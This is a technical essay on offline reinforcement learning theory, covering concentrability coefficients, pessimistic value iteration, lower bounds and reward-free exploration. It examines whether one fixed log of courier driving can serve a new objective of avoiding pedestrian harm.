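# Does a Fixed Dataset's Adequacy Depend on the Objective Later Optimised Against It?

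## What it means for a dataset to cover an objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner, usually a computer program, looks for a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total score over time. In the standard version, it finds the rule by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must work out a good rule using only a fixed set of records of earlier decisions, made by people or other programs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the usual reason for working offline, which is that in settings such as clinical trials and online education, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately, and experiments on real patients or users can go badly wrong.

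Datasets often remain in use after their original purpose has passed. Suppose a courier firm has logged years of driving by people it paid for speed, and now wants to train an automated van that avoids hurting pedestrians. The log contains a lot of fast driving and very little slow driving past schools. The same log may be ample for learning to deliver quickly but nearly useless for learning to deliver safely, or it may serve both purposes. Which is true depends partly on the records and partly on the new objective, and the theory of offline learning offers a way to separate these two factors.

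### Decisions, objectives and adequate data

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (where the van is, what is around it), the learner takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities, called transitions, that depend only on the current state and action. A reward is a number attached to each state and action that the designer wants to be high. A cost is a similar number that the designer wants to be low. The designer can either subtract the cost from the reward or cap it. Capping it makes the problem a constrained decision process. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

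A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γ^t, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which later rewards still matter. Other treatments drop the discount and stop the process after a fixed horizon of H steps.

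An objective here is the criterion used to judge the trained policy, which may be a reward, a cost, a constraint or an attitude to risk. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the actions in the dataset, and the target policy is the one the learner is meant to match, normally the best under the objective. A dataset is adequate for an objective if some learner can use it to find, with high probability, a policy within a stated tolerance of the best one, in every world the assumptions allow. Adequacy is a property of the data because only some learner has to succeed, and a poor algorithm can fail on good data. Success is required in every allowed world so that a lucky guess doesn't count. A program may correctly guess that vans should slow down near schools, but the data are adequate only if they would also have led it to the right policy if the facts had been different.

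An experimenter normally chooses a question and then gathers data to answer it. In the courier's case the data came first, so nobody could steer the drivers towards situations that would later prove informative about harm.

### The concentrability coefficient

To compare a policy with a set of records, theorists first describe where the policy goes. Its occupancy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state s and takes each action a there:

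$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor in front makes the frequencies add up to one. Let μ(s,a) be the corresponding frequency in the distribution that generated the records. The support of μ is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives positive probability. The concentrability coefficient, in the form used by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, is the largest ratio between the two:

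$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

By convention 0/0 counts as 0, so pairs that the policy never visits do not raise the coefficient. The coefficient is never below 1, because the policy's frequencies and the records' frequencies both add up to one, so the policy's cannot be smaller for every pair. It equals 1 when the records have the same distribution as the policy.

A two-state version of the van example shows how occupancy depends on the policy. The van starts on a clear road and can drive fast or slowly. At either speed, it moves from the clear road to a school street at the next step. If it drives fast on the school street, it returns to the clear road; if it drives slowly, it has an even chance of still being there at the next step. Under a hurried policy, the van always drives fast, so it alternates between the two states. With γ = 1/2, chosen for simple arithmetic,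 the clear road's share of discounted occupancy is ½(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Under a careful policy, the van drives fast on the clear road and slowly on the school street. The shares x (clear road) and y (school street) then satisfy y = ½(x + ½y) and x + y = 1, so x = 0.6 and y = 0.4.

| State and action | Share of records | Hurried: occupancy | Hurried: ratio | Careful: occupancy | Careful: ratio |
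|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, fast | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Clear road, slow | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| School street, fast | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| School street, slow | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 20 |

The coefficient is 1.11 for the hurried policy and 20 for the careful one. The difference comes from the row for slow driving past the school, which has few records. More data can compensate for a coefficient of 20, since a thousand records contain about twenty of slow driving past the school and ten thousand contain about two hundred. If the drivers had never slowed down there, the careful policy's coefficient would be infinite, and more years of the same driving would not change that.

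The formula contains no reward, and the calculation used none. Occupancy depends on the starting state, the transitions and the policy. In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) write a policy's value, scaled by (1−γ), as the average reward under its occupancy, Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a). For a fixed policy, changing the objective changes r but not d_π, μ or their ratio.

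### From covering every policy to covering one

When there are too many states to store a value for each, a learner fits a function to the values, and most fitting methods minimise the average squared error over the data. Older guarantees needed the largest error over all states to be small, which such methods do not ensure, so Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, derived bounds in terms of average squared errors. These bounds need the coefficient because a new policy may visit states in different proportions from the data: if the squared error averages e under μ, it averages at most C(π)·e under π. For the careful van, an average squared error of 0.01 in the records could be as large as 0.2 on the road.

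The early results needed this conversion for a very wide range of policies. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) proved bounds that grow with how strongly the future states reached under different policies can concentrate relative to the sampling distribution. It assumed a simulator from which the learner could draw any transition, so whether the condition held depended mostly on the environment. For a fixed log, the same condition places a strong requirement on past behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) gives a simple form of the condition and credits the original to Munos. This form, all-policy coverage, requires one constant to bound the ratio for every distribution that any policy can produce at any step.

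Theorists required the data to cover every policy because of how the algorithms chose one. As Jiang and Xie explain, a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can select any policy whose value it has overestimated. The data must therefore cover whichever policy the learner picks, and nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

The all-policy coefficient can be enormous. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which each action leads down a different branch for H steps and only the ends of the branches give a reward. Every end gives 1 or 0 with equal chances, except one that gives 1 slightly more often. With two actions and twenty steps there are about a million ends. For each end, some policy reaches it with certainty, but any data distribution must split its probability among them all, so the coefficient is at least about a million however one collects the data. Chen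 and Jiang prove that no learner can find the better end with a number of samples that grows only polynomially in the horizon, even if it may choose the most favourable data distribution. The problems in their proof share the same transitions and differ only in which end is better, so a learner told the rewards in advance would need no data. Real tasks can have the same difficulty. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so even perfectly uniform data would leave a coefficient that grows with the number of positions.

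All-policy coverage is also stricter than necessary in easy cases. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the data mostly show the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but the older theorems still required a bound for policies that choose the bad action. Their guarantee therefore got worse because the data contained few examples of the bad action, even though a good policy would avoid it.

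Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) based their analysis on single-policy coverage instead, which requires the coefficient to be bounded only for the target policy. This weaker condition had appeared in earlier work, but they used it to treat the whole range from pure expert demonstrations, where the coefficient is 1, to broad exploratory data. In the tree above, records that follow only the best branch have a coefficient of 1 for the best policy, but the all-policy coefficient is infinite because the other branches are missing from the records.

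All-policy coverage suits a reward-free guarantee, meaning that one dataset yields a near-optimal policy for any reward chosen afterwards. Single-policy coverage supports a guarantee for one objective at a time.

### Pessimism

Single-policy coverage is enough only if the learner discounts high estimates that rest on little evidence. Rashidinejad and colleagues show why with a one-state problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two actions, and the dataset has 999 records of the good one and one record of the bad one. There is a one-in-four chance that the bad action's only record shows a 1, which makes its average higher than the good action's, and adding more records of the good action does not correct this error.

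Pessimism does remove it. The learner subtracts from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as the number of records of that action grows, then chooses the action with the highest result. This result is a lower confidence bound, which means the true average is very probably above it. One standard penalty is √(log(2A/δ)/(2N)), where A is the number of actions, N is the number of records of the action being scored, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the good action scores 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the lucky one scores 1 − 1.48 = −0.48, so the learner chooses the good action.

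Jiang and Xie explain in two steps why this needs only one well-covered policy. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, and that bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimated the best action, and poor estimates of other actions don't raise this limit. The same argument works for any other well-covered policy, so the learner's loss relative to that policy is limited even when the records cover the best policy badly. In the one-state case, Chen and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the target's coefficient and to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance.

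The term "pessimism" can mislead in a discussion of safety, because it means caution about thin evidence, not about harm. In the van's log, slow driving past the school makes up one record in fifty, so a pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of an action that a safety engineer would like it to consider.

### How the objective can still matter

Because the reward does not appear in the coefficient, an objective must affect it in some other way, most directly by changing which policy is the target. If the van earns one point for every fast step, the hurried policy scores 1, the careful one scores 0.6, and the relevant coefficient is 1.11. If the van also loses three points for every fast step on the school street, the hurried policy falls to 0, the careful one stays at 0.6 and becomes the best available, and the relevant coefficient is 20. Rashidinejad and colleagues note in passing that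 the optimal action "implicitly depends on the reward distribution". The older theory had little reason to address this dependence because the all-policy coefficient is 20 under both objectives.

Objectives also differ in how precisely the learner must know the values. The number of records needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε quadruples the number needed. Every record shows whether a step was fast enough to earn a point, but an injury that happens once in a hundred thousand trips may not appear in the log, even if the log covers the right streets and speeds.

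The records must also contain what the new objective takes as input. Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward of every state and action, so it needs the data only to learn the transitions. Under that assumption, an analyst can relabel the data by keeping the recorded states and actions and attaching new rewards or costs to them. But if harm depends on how close a pedestrian stood, and the van logged only its position and speed, the analyst cannot compute the new label.

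Finally, a learner that fits functions must be able to represent the new values. The literature repeatedly uses two conditions for this. Realizability means that the class of functions contains the true value function. Bellman completeness, usually the stronger condition, means that adding the immediate reward to the discounted next-state prediction of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Both conditions depend on the reward, so a class that suits delivery times may fail for a penalty that jumps at the school gate. A richer class may not help, because adding functions can break completeness, as Che points out. Nor can coverage always make up for a weak class. Che's survey of known results includes a case where the class contains every policy's value function and the data cover every policy. If the records are isolated transitions from an arbitrary distribution, no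 learner can succeed on every such task with a reasonable number of samples. The same conditions suffice when the records are whole trajectories from a behaviour policy.

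## How the objective decides which behaviour the data must cover

A reward affects single-policy coverage by determining the target policy. C(r) denotes the concentrability coefficient of the best policy under a reward r. In a problem with one state, the best policy always takes the same action, so the coefficient, as Chen and colleagues write it, is 1 divided by that action's share of the records. If a new reward makes a rare action the best one, the coefficient becomes large, or infinite if the action never appears in the records.

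### One log, two objectives

Suppose a log holds 10,000 records of one decision with three options, and each record shows whether the trip harmed anyone. The last column gives the highest harm rate consistent with the logged outcomes at 95% confidence.

| Action | Records | Coefficient if this action is best | Harms recorded | Upper bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9,500 | 1.05 | 19 | 0.29% |
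| Medium | 490 | 20.4 | 0 | 0.61% |
| Slow | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 26% |

If the objective is speed, the fast action is best and the log is close to ideal. If the objective is to avoid harm, and the slow action is in fact harmless, the slow action is best and the coefficient is 1,000. A log that contained the three actions equally often would have a coefficient of 3 whichever action was best.

A pessimistic learner judges each action by its upper bound on harm, so it keeps the fast action even though that is the only one with recorded harms. This is reasonable, because if the slow action harmed someone on one trip in twenty, 25 times the recorded rate for the fast action, ten records would still show no harm about 60% of the time.

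Giving harm more weight doesn't change the learner's choice. Suppose a fast trip earns 1 point, a slow trip earns 0.5, and each harm subtracts λ points. If fast trips truly cause harm 0.2% of the time, slow becomes the better action once λ passes 250. But the learner compares lower bounds, which are about 1 − 0.0029λ for fast and 0.5 − 0.26λ for slow. Fast has the higher bound at every λ, because λ multiplies the uncertainty about slow trips as well as the harm from fast ones.

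The coefficient jumps from 1.05 to 1,000 as λ crosses 250, but the learner's loss from staying with fast grows gradually, from 0.002 points a trip at λ = 251 to 1.5 at λ = 1,000. So a large coefficient is a serious problem only when the well-covered actions are much worse than the best one.

For the pure harm objective, adequacy also depends on the tolerance. No action can have a harm rate below zero, so the harm rate of fast is at most 0.29 percentage points higher than that of slow. A designer who tolerates half a point can use this log, but one who tolerates a tenth of a point needs to know more about the slow action. The log would have to contain about 1,450 harmless slow trips for the learner to switch to slow. If one trip in a thousand is slow, that requires about 1.45 million records.

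### Pessimistic value iteration

With more than one state, the learner also has to account for where each action leads. Value iteration does this by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Chen and colleagues describe a pessimistic version, for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. For each state s and action a, count the records n(s,a). Estimate the transition probabilities P̂ from the fractions of those records that led to each next state.
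2. Compute a penalty b(s,a), which in its simplest form is of order 1/((1−γ)√n(s,a)). Cap it near 1/(1−γ), the most that any policy could earn. A pair with no records gets the full cap.
3. Update the score of each pair, a step called a backup: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{0,\ r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)V(s') - b(s,a)\}$, where V(s′) is the highest score of any action in s′.
4. Repeat the backup until the scores settle, which happens quickly because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Then choose the action with the highest score in each state.

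Because of the backup, a penalty also affects earlier decisions. If the only good action in a state is rarely recorded, that state gets a low value, and so does every action that leads to it.

The two-state van log shows the size of this effect. Take 10,000 records, a penalty of 2/√n, and estimated transitions that happen to be exact, and drop the floor at zero because this example has negative rewards. When fast driving on the school street costs three points, the learner picks the careful policy and values it at 1.06 from the clear road, where the true value is 1.20. The shortfall of 0.14 is the average penalty under the careful policy's occupancy, multiplied by the effective horizon of 2:

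$$2\,(0.6\times 0.026 + 0.4\times 0.141) = 0.14.$$

Almost four-fifths of it comes from slow driving past the school. When the reward is speed alone, the target is the hurried policy, and the shortfall from the same log is 0.06.

Here the learner chooses the rare slow action, unlike in the log of 10,000 trips. It knows the charge for every step and needs the records only to learn where the van goes next. In the harm log, the learner does not know the harm rate and has only ten slow outcomes from which to estimate it. The learner therefore needs less from the data when an analyst can compute the new objective exactly from recorded states and actions than when the learner must estimate the objective's costs.

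Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why the loss depends on the target's path. They split the loss of a learned policy into three parts. Spurious correlation is the error in the value estimates along the learned policy's own path, and it can be large because the learner favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error along the target policy's path. Optimisation error comes from failing to pick the action with the highest score, and it adds nothing if the learner always picks that action. A valid penalty, meaning one at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, stops spurious correlation from adding to the loss. For a task with H steps, what remains is

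$$\text{loss} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The bound averages the penalties over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. If the reward changes, the same penalties give a different bound because the best policy visits different states and actions.

This result holds without a minimum level of coverage, even if the people who made the records changed their behaviour over time. But it requires outcomes to depend on the recorded state and action in the same way as in the real task. If couriers slowed down only on ice, and the log didn't record ice, the ten slow trips would be weak evidence about slow driving in general.

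### How many records are enough

For one state, Chen and colleagues prove that the pessimistic choice loses at most 4√(C log(4A/δ)/N) with probability 1 − δ, if N is at least 8C log(2/δ). Here N is the total number of records and A is the number of actions. With three actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 9,200 records if fast is best and about 8.8 million if slow is best. The constants are loose, so the ratio of 950 is more informative than either figure.

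For a full decision process with S states, the sufficient number of records is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C(r)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The learner may have to find the right action in each state, which accounts for the factor S. Only about one record in C is useful for the target policy's least covered state-action pair, so the number of records needed grows in proportion to C. Long horizons also require many records, because the factor 1/(1−γ)³ is a million at γ = 0.99. An earlier bound by Rashidinejad and colleagues had a fifth power in place of the cube, which would require 10,000 times as many records at the same γ. The improvement came partly from a penalty that also uses the variance of the next state's value, so that predictable transitions get smaller penalties.

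This guarantee holds even if C is unknown. The learner only has to be accurate on the states and actions the target policy visits, not across the whole environment, so the bound can be far smaller than S²A, the number of values needed to describe every transition.

When C is very small, a learner needs almost no information about the rewards in the log. With one state and C below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, so a learner can find it by copying the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss of this rule shrinks exponentially with the number of records, but that the rule fails completely when C is above 2. In the harm log, copying gives the fast action. Assuming that C is small for a new objective therefore means assuming that the people in the records already behaved well by that objective, which is doubtful if they were pursuing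 something else.

Some objectives keep the coefficient small by construction. A designer can penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy π₀, usually by subtracting 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the one-state case, the best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to π₀(a)·exp(η r(a)). With rewards between 0 and 1, it takes no action more than exp(η) times as often as the reference policy does, so the coefficient is at most exp(η) if the reference policy produced the records. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a pessimistic method whose error under such objectives falls in proportion to 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n. But the penalty achieves this by changing which policy counts as best. In the harm log with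 η = 1, the best policy would still take the slow action only about once in a thousand trips.

### Why no learner can do without coverage

These bounds show that coverage is sufficient. To show that it is also necessary, we delete the ten slow records from the log and let h be the harm rate of the safest remaining action. We then compare two worlds that are identical except that slow trips never cause harm in world A and always cause harm in world B.

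Nobody in the log took the slow action, so both worlds produce the same data with the same probabilities. Any learner must therefore choose slow with the same probability p in both. In world A it loses at least (1 − p)h, because it sometimes passes up the harmless action. In world B it loses at least p(1 − h), because it sometimes takes the harmful one. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when p = h, where both equal h(1 − h).

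No learner can therefore guarantee a loss below h(1 − h), however many records of the other actions it has. This limit is just under 0.2 percentage points if h is 0.2%, and 25 points if half of all recorded trips cause harm.

The coefficient also differs between the two worlds. It is infinite in world A, where slow is best, and close to 1 in world B if fast is the safest recorded action. Since the data are identical, nobody can tell from the log which value applies. The coefficient depends on the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

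A few records of the slow action make it possible in principle to tell the worlds apart, but may be too few to do so reliably. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the formula for N, up to logarithms. In their construction, each of S − 1 rewarding states has two actions, one of which keeps the process in that state slightly longer. That action varies from state to state, and a policy within ε of the best must choose it in most of them. Learning which action it is in most states takes an amount of information proportional to S. But only about one record in C comes from these states, and the two actions differ so little that the average record carries information of order (1−γ)³ε²/C at most. The number of records needed is therefore at least of order S·C/((1−γ)³ε²), so a better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on C.

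### Learning about actions that nobody took

The two-world argument works because nothing in the records limits what the slow action might do. An assumption that links actions to one another can rule out one of the worlds.

The standard example is the linear decision process. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers φ(s,a), called features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of them. Jin and colleagues apply pessimistic value iteration here with regression in place of counting. At each step h they form the matrix Λₕ, the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus the identity matrix, and prove that

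$$\text{loss} \le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\sqrt{u_h}\,\big],\qquad u_h=\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h,$$

where φₕ is the feature list of the state and action at step h, and β grows with d and H. The quantity uₕ is roughly 1 divided by the number of records that carry information in the direction of φ. If every pair has a feature of its own, it is exactly 1/(n+1), and the method reduces to counting. If pairs share features, a record of one pair also informs the learner about others. The loss shrinks like 1/√K in the number K of recorded trajectories, provided that information accumulates steadily in every feature direction that the target policy uses.

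The same reasoning applies to the harm log, again without the slow records. If the harm rate is a straight-line function of speed and medium lies halfway between slow and fast, the slow rate is twice the medium rate minus the fast rate. If every outcome were equally noisy, the variance of this estimate would be proportional to 4/490 + 1/9,500, or about 1/121. The log would then estimate the slow rate about as precisely as 121 direct records of the slow action. The slow action's coefficient is infinite when measured by state-action pairs but about 83 when measured by features. Jiang and Xie make the general point that feature coverage can be finite when the ratio of frequencies is not.

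Nearly all of this information comes from the 490 medium trips. If every trip had been fast, the log would determine only one point on the line, not its slope, and the feature coefficient would also be infinite. Varied behaviour is therefore more useful here than another ten thousand records of the usual behaviour.

A finite coefficient may still be too large. If the true harm rates are 0.2% for fast and 0.1% for medium, the extrapolated slow rate has a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points. That is larger than the 0.2-point difference between slow and fast, so we could not tell from this log which of the two is safer, even if the straight-line model were correct.

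The assumption may also be wrong. Very slow vehicles can cause collisions, and a log without slow trips would not show this. The feature bound relies on the assumption to exclude world B, and the data cannot confirm that world B should be excluded. This problem is more pressing when the objective changes, because the new reward must be linear in the same features as the old one.

The assumption is even harder to defend with neural networks. Jiang and Xie describe a common shortcut, computing the penalty from the network's last-layer features, and note that it breaks the guarantee. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, also warns that linear bounds with arbitrary network features can give misleading confidence. He suggests testing the fit on held-out records and checking whether the errors grow with the horizon. Such tests can expose a poor fit only where records exist,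 and there are none in the region where the slow action lies.

### When every covered policy is unsafe

One might object that coverage matters less than this suggests, since pessimism works with any dataset. Jin and colleagues describe the learned policy as the "best effort" that the data allow. Even when the data cover the best policy badly, the learned policy is not much worse than any policy they cover well.

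This is a strength. Suppose fast trips in the log had caused harm 5% of the time, with everything else unchanged. The learner would switch to medium trips, whose upper bound is 0.61%, and do far better than the couriers did, even with no slow records. Steier writes that with an infinite coefficient, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions. That is right if improvement means getting arbitrarily close to the best policy, but too strong if it means doing better than the recorded behaviour.

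However, the guarantee is relative to the policies the data cover. If all of them are dangerous, a learner can choose a dangerous policy and still meet the guarantee. "Best effort" means that no method could guarantee a much smaller loss from the same data across all the worlds the assumptions allow. The guarantee doesn't limit how much harm the chosen policy causes.

Other forms of pessimism have the same gap. Jiang and Xie point out that a learner can maximise its worst-case return, minimise its worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best policy in each possible world), or maximise its worst-case advantage over a reference policy, and that these objectives lead to different choices. In worlds A and B, with h at one half, maximising worst-case return means staying with the recorded action, which loses 50 points in world A. Minimising worst-case regret means choosing between that action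 and the slow one with equal probability, which halves the largest possible loss but leaves a 50% chance of taking an action that may always cause harm. If the reference policy is the couriers' own behaviour, the learner can guarantee doing no worse than they did, but that guarantee permits harm at the couriers' rate.

A designer who needs an absolute standard can compare each action's upper bound on harm with it. In the original log of 10,000 trips, the lowest upper bound is 0.29%, so if the standard is one harm in a thousand trips, the log can't show that any of the three actions meets it. A pessimistic learner that must choose an action will still choose the fast one. Steier recommends delaying deployment when coverage is poor, until more data are available.

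## When one dataset serves every objective

A dataset can be complete enough to serve any reward, because the reward doesn't affect where actions lead. If the data lets a learner estimate the transitions accurately in every state a policy can reach, the learner can compute how often each policy would visit each state, and then score the policies under any reward it is given.

The two-state van log comes close to this. Its only uncertain transition follows slow driving on the school street, where the van has an even chance of staying. If p is the chance of staying, the careful policy spends a share 1/(3 − p) of its discounted time there, which is 0.4 when p = 0.5. About 200 of the 10,000 records show slow driving there, so the estimate of p has a standard error of 0.035. If the estimate were two standard errors too high, the computed share would be 0.412. For any reward between 0 and 1, that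 error changes the policy's estimated average reward by at most 0.012, and the errors for other policies are no larger. A learner that plans with the estimated transitions therefore loses at most about 0.024, whichever of these rewards it is given. The concentrability coefficient rises from 1.11 to 20 when the careful policy becomes the target, but 10,000 records are enough for either target at this tolerance.

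### Collecting data before anyone names a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one that analysed pessimism, showed how to gather such data on purpose. Their learner first acts in the environment for many episodes of H steps without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy from the records alone. The method works as follows:

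1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise. Run an ordinary trial-and-error learner on this reward and keep all the policies it tries.
2. Change each of these policies so that it acts at random on reaching s at step h. The records will then include every action there.
3. Draw policies at random from the whole collection, run them and record what happens.
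4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records. When a reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

Some states are so hard to reach that no method could collect many records of them. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and ε is the tolerance. There are at most SH such combinations of state and step, and reaching one changes a policy's total reward by at most H, so together they change its value by at most ε/2. For every other combination and every action, any policy's visit probability is at most 2SAH times the data's, where A is the number of actions. This is all-policy coverage, with a constant that depends only on the size of the problem.

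After on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the estimated value of every policy under every reward between 0 and 1 is very probably within ε of its true value. The learner may then underrate the best policy by up to ε, stop planning up to ε short of the best estimated value, and overrate its own choice by up to ε, so the policy it chooses is at most 3ε worse than the best one.

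The guarantee also holds when a designer chooses rewards adaptively. It can fail only if the sampled transitions happen to be unrepresentative, which is determined before anyone chooses a reward. A representative sample works for all rewards at once. The designer can therefore train a policy, dislike what it does, rewrite the reward and train again, any number of times, without collecting more data.

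If the cost at each step is also between 0 and 1, the estimated model gives every policy's expected cost, as well as its expected reward, to within ε. A policy that meets a safety constraint capping expected cost in the estimated model can therefore exceed that cap in reality by at most ε.

### Guarantees for data that already exist

The courier firm cannot use this method, because its drivers have already finished. Steier describes reward-free exploration as building coverage through upfront effort, whereas an offline learner has only the coverage the behaviour policy left.

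In *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2021) worked out what a fixed dataset can support. They assume that transition probabilities stay the same from step to step and that the learner knows each reward function. Their measure of coverage, d_m, is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that appears in the behaviour policy's data, averaged over the H steps of an episode. If that pair makes up 1% of recorded steps, d_m is 0.01.

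For one task, the number of episodes needed is of order H²/(d_m ε²), up to logarithms. For K tasks whose rewards do not depend on the data, it grows by at most a factor of order log K. For all rewards at once, it grows by a factor of S.

As an illustration, suppose a delivery round has 4 decisions, 25 states and 2 speeds, with d_m = 0.01. The tolerance is 0.1 points out of a possible 4, and the accepted chance of failure is 5%. Writing L for log(HSA/δ), which is about 8.3 here, the leading terms are:

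| Rewards the data must serve | Leading term | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed independently of the data | H²L/(d_m ε²) | 1.3 million |
| 1,000, fixed independently of the data | H²(L + log K)/(d_m ε²) | 2.4 million |
| 1,000,000, fixed independently of the data | H²(L + log K)/(d_m ε²) | 3.5 million |
| Every reward between 0 and 1 | H²SL/(d_m ε²) | 33 million |

The theorems leave out constant factors, so only the ratios are informative. Covering a million fixed objectives takes less than three times as much data as covering one, while covering all objectives takes 25 times as much. The gap narrows at looser tolerances. When the tolerance is above about 1/√(HS), which is 0.1 here, a second error term dominates the bounds for fixed objectives.

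### Why a reward chosen after seeing the data costs more

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states with equal probability, and the log holds 1,000 records of that action. Someone who has not seen the log chooses a reward that is 1 in half of those states and 0 in the rest. The learner's estimate of the expected reward will be off by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

Now suppose someone reads the log before choosing the reward, and sets the reward to 1 only in the states that appeared more than ten times. These states are overrepresented in the log, so the learner will overestimate the expected reward by about 12.5 points. This error is ten times as large as before, and since errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, removing the difference takes a hundred times as many records. In general, the number of records must be multiplied by the number of next states.

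The factor log K arises because the chance that the estimate for any one fixed reward is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of records, so keeping all K estimates accurate at once takes only modestly more data. There are 2^S ways to assign a reward of 0 or 1 to S states, and the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S. A guarantee for every reward therefore needs about as much data as a guarantee for 2^S fixed rewards.

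Under the theorem, a reward counts as fixed if it is independent of the data, even if it is written years after the data were collected. If a safety team bases a reward on a published scale of injury severity without consulting the data, the guarantee that needs less data applies. If the team instead trains a policy on the data, watches it drive and then adjusts the reward, the new reward depends on the data through the policy. Yin and Wang note that designers often do adjust rewards by trial and error, and only the guarantee for all rewards covers unlimited adjustment of this kind.

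The same split appears when the learner controls exploration. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem reward-agnostic when the rewards are unknown during exploration but limited in number and independent of the data. Their method estimates how often each policy would visit each state-action pair, then chooses a mixture of policies that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the mixture's visit frequencies. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the mixture avoids leaving any reachable pair almost unvisited. A pessimistic offline learner then uses the collected data to learn a policy for each reward.

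This takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes for a number of rewards polynomial in S, A and H, which matches the minimum for a single reward known in advance. For all rewards, it takes on the order of H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no method can improve on this second rate by more than logarithmic factors when transitions may change from step to step, so the extra factor of S is unavoidable in that setting.

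Their proof builds on a construction by Jin and colleagues, in which each action leads to many end states with almost equal probabilities. Any slight difference in these probabilities between actions can matter under some choice of rewards for the end states, so a learner that must handle every choice has to know nearly all of the probabilities. With a single fixed reward, the learner needs to know only the average reward of each action.

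The lower data requirement applies only at small tolerances. For a problem the size of the delivery round, the leading term in the bound of Li and colleagues dominates only when ε is below about one eight-millionth. Ridel and Cohen raise that threshold to about 0.01 with a method that reuses its exploration data. Li and colleagues show that many rewards can in principle require no more data than one, but Ridel and Cohen's threshold is much closer to tolerances that a designer might choose.

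### What the guarantees require

For a guarantee that holds for every reward, the data must include every state that some policy can reach and every action in those states. The single-policy bounds for a single task require less, because the data only has to cover the target policy's path. Yin and Wang leave state-action pairs with zero frequency out of d_m, so a log without any slow driving could still have a reasonably high d_m. But some reward makes the missing action the best one, and if the log does not show where that action leads, no learner can plan for it reliably.

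Rewards must also stay within a known range. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points instead of 1, any error in its estimated frequency matters a thousand times as much, and keeping the error within the same number of points takes about a million times as many records. The rule for ignoring hard-to-reach states also depends on this range. In the delivery round, the rule excludes any state that every policy reaches less than once in 8,000 rounds. A fatal collision could easily be that rare, and the guarantee would hold even if the data contained no example of one.

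The designer has to fix the tolerance before deciding how much data is enough, because a log can be adequate for every objective at one tolerance but for only some at a stricter one. If two policies differ in safety by less than the tolerance, the guarantee allows the learner to return either.

### When a new reward breaks the learner's representation

A learner that fits functions cannot always represent a reward exactly. The guarantees for finite state spaces avoid this further difficulty because the learner there stores a separate value for every state.

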